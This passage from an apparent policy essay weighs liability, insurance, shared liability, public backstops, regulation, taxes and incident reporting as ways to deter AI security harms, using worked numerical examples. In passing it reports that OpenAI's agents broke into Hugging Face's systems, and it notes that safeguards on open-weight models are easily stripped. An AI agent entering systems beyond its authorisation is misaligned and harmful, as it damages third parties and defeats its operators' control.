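| Who knows more about the risk? | The supplier | The developer, if anyone | The developer about its model; governments about weapons and enemies |
| Could the party at fault pay? | Usually | Sometimes | No |
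| Would victims sue? | Rarely | No | Yes |
| Which costs less to run? | Probably regulation | Regulation | Liability, until the catastrophe happens |

Suppose a leak costs each of a million users $10. Hardly anyone would sue alone over $10, and a class action would be expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim, so delivering the $10 million would cost at least another $10 million. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, gives a similar figure for American lawsuits, but says the federal programme for people injured by vaccines passes on about 85% of its money. At that rate, delivering the $10 million would cost about $1.8 million. But a cheap compensation scheme makes suppliers more careful only if their contributions depend on how careful they are.

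For attacks that are hard to trace, courts could raise the damages. If victims identify the responsible company one time in ten, making it pay ten times the harm would restore its incentive to prevent attacks. But a company that did $20 million of harm would then owe $200 million, which it may not have. And if victims almost never find the company, no multiple is large enough. Shavell's example of a harm that suits regulation is an odourless, invisible chemical that causes cancer, because the people exposed don't know they have anything to sue over. Similarly, the owner of a leaked mailbox may not know about the leak.

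### When a company can't pay

A company that can't pay all the damages it owes is judgment-proof, and the part it can't pay doesn't deter it. Suppose a start-up with $20 million in assets could cause a $100 million loss. It can lose only $20 million, so its effective harm share is 0.2, and neither a stricter law nor doubled damages would raise it. In the earlier worked example, a developer with that share spent nothing on security, when the ideal was $3.2 million.

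A negligence rule can sometimes do better than strict liability here. If the company has $40 million in assets and is strictly liable, it will spend only $1.4 million on security. Under a negligence rule, it will spend the full $3.2 million, because that frees it from liability, while spending less would cost it at least $3.4 million in security and expected damages. But if its assets fall below about $37 million, spending less becomes cheaper and the negligence rule loses its advantage.

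Large developers have the same problem. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) uses the coronavirus pandemic for comparison, which by one estimate cost the United States $16 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion could pay about 6% of that. It would still have a very strong reason to avoid bankruptcy, so it would probably spend something on prevention. But once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt the developer, it has no financial reason to keep the damage from getting sixteen times worse.

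The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill from the campaign group Future of Life Institute, would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm. But a strictly liable developer still can't pay damages that it doesn't have the money for.

Shavell lists several ways to deal with companies that can't pay for the harm they cause. A court can hold a richer party liable for a poorer one it has some control over. For example, it might hold a contractor liable for a small subcontractor. A developer that had to pay what its small deployers couldn't would check them before giving them access to a powerful model. But each lawsuit would involve more companies, and the developer might refuse access to useful start-ups. Requiring companies to have a minimum level of assets would also keep out start-ups, including some whose products are worth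 more than the harm they risk. The threat of prison deters people with no money, but it requires proof of a crime.

### Making rivals share the bill

Friedman proposes that when a developer of advanced AI can't pay all it owes for harm, other developers should pay the rest. The proposal is based on the American system of guaranty associations, in which surviving insurers cover claims against one that fails. Each developer would contribute according to how risky it is, using a formula that might include its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI.

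Suppose one of five developers causes a $500 billion disaster and can pay only $200 billion. If the formula divides the rest 40:30:20:10, the other four owe $120 billion, $90 billion, $60 billion and $30 billion. The victims get paid, and the four have a new reason to care about their rival's safety before any disaster. If the disaster had a 1% chance of happening, the developer facing the $120 billion bill would gain by spending up to $1.2 billion to prevent it.

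Friedman expects developers to respond by sharing safety tools, agreeing on outside audits and forming insurance pools with better terms for safer members. Large American law firms already insure one another this way, although they compete for clients. Developers might need an antitrust exemption to cooperate, and officials would have to make sure that their agreements covered only safety.

One objection is that careful companies would pay for careless ones. Friedman proposes charging riskier companies more, but the inputs he suggests mostly measure size, so a large developer with excellent security could owe more than a small reckless one. A formula based on companies' precautions would be fairer, but someone would have to inspect those precautions.

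Sharing the cost could also make each developer less careful, since others would pay part of its bill. Friedman would limit this by making the developer that caused the disaster use up its own money first. That developer would then have as much to lose as it does now, so any improvement in its behaviour would have to come from pressure by its rivals. He also considers exceptions for a company too useful to let fail, perhaps because it is close to a breakthrough in safety, but every developer would claim to qualify.

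The proposal depends on ordinary liability working, as Friedman acknowledges. If courts rarely find a developer liable, its rivals will rarely have any excess to cover. Foreign developers would also be hard to collect from, and hard for American developers to monitor. Even so, shared liability would make more money available to victims than there is now, and it would give the few companies that can understand a rival's work a reason to intervene.

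### How insurance could reward security

Insurance could enable a small company to pay for the harm it causes, and insurers could reward precautions with lower premiums. Shavell's *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* gives an example in which a precaution cuts the risk of a large loss from 10% to 7%. If the example is scaled up to the start-up with $20 million in assets, the precaution would cost $1 million and reduce the expected harm by $3 million. The last column of the table shows how much of that saving the start-up would get.

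| Insurance rule | Can the insurer check the precaution? | Start-up's saving from the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | – | $0.6 million |
| Compulsory cover for the full $100 million | Yes | $3 million |
| Compulsory cover for the full $100 million | No | Nothing |

The start-up buys the precaution only if an insurer can check for it and lowers the premium in return. If the insurer can't check, compulsory insurance makes the problem worse, because the start-up no longer risks even its own $20 million. Shavell concludes that in such cases a government might do better to forbid liability insurance than to require it.

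Insurers that can't check whether a company has taken a precaution usually cover only part of the loss. If a richer company insures $60 million of the $100 million and bears the other $40 million, the precaution saves it $1.2 million, so it is still worth buying. A judgment-proof company wouldn't choose even this partial cover. Full cover would cost the start-up about $10 million in premiums, and four-fifths of that would pay for losses it couldn't have paid itself.

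Compulsory insurance also affects whether a company operates at all. If the start-up took the precaution, it would pay $1 million for it and a $7 million premium. If its product earns less than $8 million, the start-up will close, as it should when the product is worth less than the harm it risks.

### What insurers now cover

Until recently, most business insurance didn't mention AI. According to the law firm Fenwick, a cyber policy might still cover a data breach involving an AI system, and a policy for technology errors might cover a software failure. Insurers are now adding AI exclusions more often than explicit AI cover.

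The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard wording that many American insurers use. Its optional exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by Big I, a trade association of insurance agents. A narrower exclusion removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. A third, ISO's *Exclusion* (2025), applies to injuries and damage caused by a company's products or finished work.

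These exclusions apply to general liability policies, which mostly cover injuries, property damage and harm to reputation. Most losses from AI attacks so far have involved money or data, so the exclusions may matter less for security than the publicity suggests. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, thinks that cyber or property insurance may still cover business interruptions involving AI. But where the exclusions do apply, they rule out anything "arising out of" generative AI, so an insurer could refuse a claim in which a hijacked assistant played only a small part.

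The insurer W. R. Berkley has gone further with an exclusion it calls "absolute". The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that it would apply to any claim resulting from the use of AI in any form. Berkley wrote it for policies that cover company directors, managers of benefit plans, and professional errors, according to Carrier Management (2026). It could matter more for attacks, because a deployer might claim on its professional errors policy when a customer sues over a hijacked agent.

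Regulators have mostly allowed the exclusions. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report that state insurance commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damages. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August 2026. No state-approved insurance product replaced the missing cover. Some specialist cover exists outside the state-approved market. Since 2025, for example, the start-up Armilla has arranged policies for AI failures through insurers at Lloyd's of London.

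Most insurers still don't mention AI in their policies, which could lead to disputed claims, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that a broad AI exclusion could also create "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has a commercial interest in AI cover being available.

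CSIS argues that insurers have become the most important regulators of AI in American business, and that they regulate by withdrawing coverage. In its view, most businesses effectively can't do what they can't insure. That seems too strong, because a travel agency can still use an AI assistant without insurance, and many probably don't know they have lost their coverage. An exclusion can even make a rich deployer more careful, since it has to bear the loss itself, but a small deployer may fail to pay its victims.

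*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, argues that insurers should promote good practice instead of excluding AI from coverage. Some may find this profitable, because lawyers and insurers who can tell good AI security from bad can sell that expertise. Carrier Management quotes a prediction that some insurers will cover AI risks for an extra premium.

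### Why insurers need loss data

To reward a precaution, an insurer has to know how much the precaution reduces losses. Suppose it wants to confirm that a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a claim from 10% to 7%. It would have to follow about 1,350 companies with the precaution and 1,350 without it for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the risks were 1% and 0.7%, it would need nearly 15,000 of each. Most of the companies would be using different AI models by the end of the year, so the result might no longer apply to them.

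Insurers also need to see what their customers do. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that many AI developers disclose too little about their safety measures and tests for outsiders to verify their claims. An insurer can demand access before it sells a policy, but it still has to know which facts matter.

Even with good data, insurers would worry about many claims arriving at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If the losses are independent, the expected claims are about $10 million, and the insurer will rarely pay more than $20 million. If all the deployers use the same model and the losses come from a single flaw that affects them all, the insurer has a 1% chance of paying $1 billion. The expected claims are the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second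 case.

### Compulsory insurance or a public backstop?

Compulsory insurance suits small deployers of agents that can move money or control machinery. Losses that are large for these deployers are manageable for an insurer. The insurer can also check an agent's permissions and confirmation steps more easily than it can examine a model's training. Too few insurers are willing to sell this cover today, so a government could start with a low compulsory amount and raise it as the market grows.

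Insurers may refuse to sell even when the need is obvious. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, American vaccine makers, aircraft makers, day-care providers and towns struggled to buy liability insurance because nobody could predict what courts would award. The vaccine compensation programme grew out of that crisis.

No private insurer has enough money to cover a catastrophe, and the government will probably end up paying whether or not it has promised to. A public backstop makes the government's commitment explicit, with private insurance covering losses up to some amount and the government covering a layer above it. American nuclear law adds an industry layer between the two. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators contribute up to a fixed limit.

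A free backstop would subsidise dangerous work, so the government could charge developers a fee equal to the backstop's expected cost. For a $100 billion layer, the fee would be $100 million a year if the annual risk were 0.1%, and $1 billion if it were 1%. Nobody can say which figure is closer, and a government under pressure from developers would probably choose the lower one. The fee should also depend on each developer's precautions, which inspectors would have to check. A backstop is therefore a good way to pay victims, but preventing the disaster also requires safety rules.

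### Rules that apply before anyone is hurt

A rule can help even if regulators don't know the ideal level of care. Suppose two companies could each cause a $100 million loss on the curve in the earlier worked example. One has $20 million in assets and the other can pay in full. Under liability alone, the poorer company spends nothing on care and the richer one spends $3.2 million, for a combined expected cost of $15.2 million. If a regulator underestimates the ideal and requires each to spend at least $2 million, the combined cost is $11.4 million with the rule alone. Adding liability lowers it to $10.9 million because the richer company then spends more than the minimum. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, likewise found that using both is generally better than using either alone.

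Several European and American rules now set such minimums for AI.

| Rule | When it applies | Main security duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting since September 11, 2026; most other duties from December 11, 2027 | Warn authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw; provide security updates, normally for at least five years |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable models | Duties since August 2, 2025; fines possible since August 2, 2026 | Test models against attack; reduce serious risks; protect the model and its hardware; report serious incidents |
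| EU ban on "nudification" apps | December 2, 2026 | Keep these apps off the market |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Publish a safety framework, including how the developer secures model weights; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours |

The Cyber Resilience Act is most useful when losses are small and spread across many people. A user who would never sue over a flawed assistant still benefits if its maker has to fix it. The Act covers software products and the online services they depend on, so it would normally cover a travel agency's phone app, but it might not cover an assistant that people use only through a website. Regulators will have to decide what counts as an adequate update for prompt injection, since no patch removes it completely.

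The AI Act's security duties address the theft of model weights, for which liability does very little. A developer has to protect its model whether or not anyone could trace a later crime to the theft. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more.

Nudification apps meet almost every criterion for regulation. Victims often can't identify who made the picture. Shavell notes that courts are poor at valuing harm that isn't financial, and that a fine can strengthen a wrongdoer's incentive to avoid harm without changing what the victim receives. Officials need no special knowledge to see that an app for undressing people has little legitimate use. The European ban, which also covers AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, will be harder to apply to a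 general image generator like Grok, because the same feature can also edit holiday photographs.

California's SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly concern catastrophes. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Most of its categories of reportable incident require death, injury or a catastrophe, so a break-in that only costs another company money may not count. These categories leave out much the same victims as the economic loss rule does.

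California's penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could face a European fine of €300 million for breaking the rules on the most capable models. Such a developer would lose less money by breaking California's law than by delaying a valuable model by a week. The law may still work through publicity, and a court can compare a developer's published framework with what the developer did.

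### Safe harbours in exchange for certified standards

Ball proposes letting developers avoid some liability by meeting standards that private organisations set. A government commission would license these organisations, which would audit each participating developer once a year. In return, a certified developer couldn't be sued for harm caused by people who misuse its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the certifier found that it had stopped complying.

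His main argument is that AI resembles the telephone network or the electricity supply. People use both to commit all kinds of crimes, but victims can't sue the phone company for fraud committed over the phone. He also argues that almost any misuse of a general-purpose intelligence is foreseeable in some sense, so a liability rule based on foreseeability has no clear limit. With standards, developers would know their obligations in advance instead of having a jury decide them afterward.

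The safe harbour would cover only misuse by others, so OpenAI could still be liable for its own agents' break-in at Hugging Face.

The best objection to Ball's proposal is that developers would choose their own certifiers and could pick lenient ones, much as software vendors chose lenient laboratories under the Common Criteria. Ball replies that a negligent certifier could lose its licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits. Developers would therefore avoid a certifier with lax clients. But this penalty would also hit careful developers, and a commission might hesitate to expose half the industry to lawsuits over one company's failure.

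Victims of ordinary carelessness would also lose a claim and get nothing in exchange. Ball suggests a milder version in which either the protection ends above a set amount of damage, such as $500 million, or a certified developer is presumed careful until a victim proves otherwise. The presumption seems better because it rewards certification but still lets a victim win if the standard was out of date or the audit missed something.

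### Taxes on external harm

A tax can make a company pay for a risk even when the company couldn't pay for the resulting harm. In an example of Shavell's, a company with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage. It couldn't pay the full damages, but it can pay a $10,000 tax equal to the expected harm.

Under a tax equal to the expected harm, the start-up in the earlier example would owe $10 million if it took no care and $2 million if it spent the ideal $3.2 million on security. It would choose to spend the $3.2 million because doing so would save it $4.8 million overall. A flat tax of $5 million would raise money but wouldn't change what the start-up spent on security.

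Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, include cyberattacks and catastrophic risk among the harms a tax might target. They point out that governments already know how to collect and audit taxes, and the US Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority when other laws would need more votes. The revenue could also pay for inspectors.

But they acknowledge that nobody can forecast well which of a model's abilities criminals will exploit. A practical tax would therefore have to use a proxy, such as computing power or revenue, and a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size. That makes a tax on AI more promising for funding oversight or a public backstop than for improving security.

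### Incident reporting

Incident reports would help with nearly all of these proposals. Insurers could use them to set premiums, regulators to update standards, and victims to learn that they have grounds to sue. With a shared record, Hugging Face would also have learned sooner whose agents were in its systems, if OpenAI had understood its own alerts in time to report them.

An incident report can become evidence against the company that files it, so a developer might prefer not to investigate, as Ramakrishnan's warning about liability implies. Aviation has dealt with a similar problem by giving limited protection from penalties to pilots who report their own mistakes. Protecting AI incident reports from use in court would probably produce more of them, but a rule that also kept the reports from victims would defeat one purpose of reporting. A reasonable compromise would require the developer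 to tell victims what happened but bar the use of its internal analysis in court.

Regulators would also have to keep reports of unrepaired flaws secure. A company that sells in several places may have to report the same incident to one authority within 24 hours, another within 72 hours and a third within 15 days, each with its own definitions. This paperwork could take up time that engineers need to stop the attack.

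### What rules cost

Standards for AI go out of date quickly. Many laws use thresholds based on the computing power used to train models to decide which ones to regulate. Ball observes that these thresholds didn't account for reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from a later stage of training. Developers also change their models almost weekly, so it isn't always clear what counts as a new model. Ball would regulate companies instead of models, including how they use models internally, and the Hugging Face breach is a good argument for that. An outdated standard can do harm if companies spend money complying with it instead of addressing newer dangers.

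Compliance also costs small companies proportionately more. A $500,000 audit takes 0.05% of a company's revenue if it earns $1 billion a year, but 25% if it earns $2 million. California therefore applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But small companies are also the least able to pay for the harm they cause, so liability gives them little incentive to prevent it, and exempting them from regulation removes another. Scaling the duties to what an agent can do would work better than scaling them to its maker's revenue. Regulators could then require a two-person company whose agent moves other people's money to use confirmation steps, but not to pay for a full audit.

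Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the hardest case for every instrument here. Their developers usually can't monitor who uses them, and Ball notes that people with the weights can often remove the safeguards using very little computing power. A developer can publish a safer version, but a criminal won't install it. Ball also fears that courts would in effect hold open-weight developers strictly liable, because a developer could always have protected its model better by keeping it closed.

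Ball wrote in 2025 that the benefits of the best open models probably outweighed the risks they added, but warned that this could change. As an example of the benefits, Hugging Face used an open model to investigate its own break-in. Since nobody can recall an open model, a regulator's best chance to limit the harm is to have the developer test, before release, what the model can do with its safeguards removed. A country that forbids a release because of such a test protects itself only if developers elsewhere don't publish an equally capable model.
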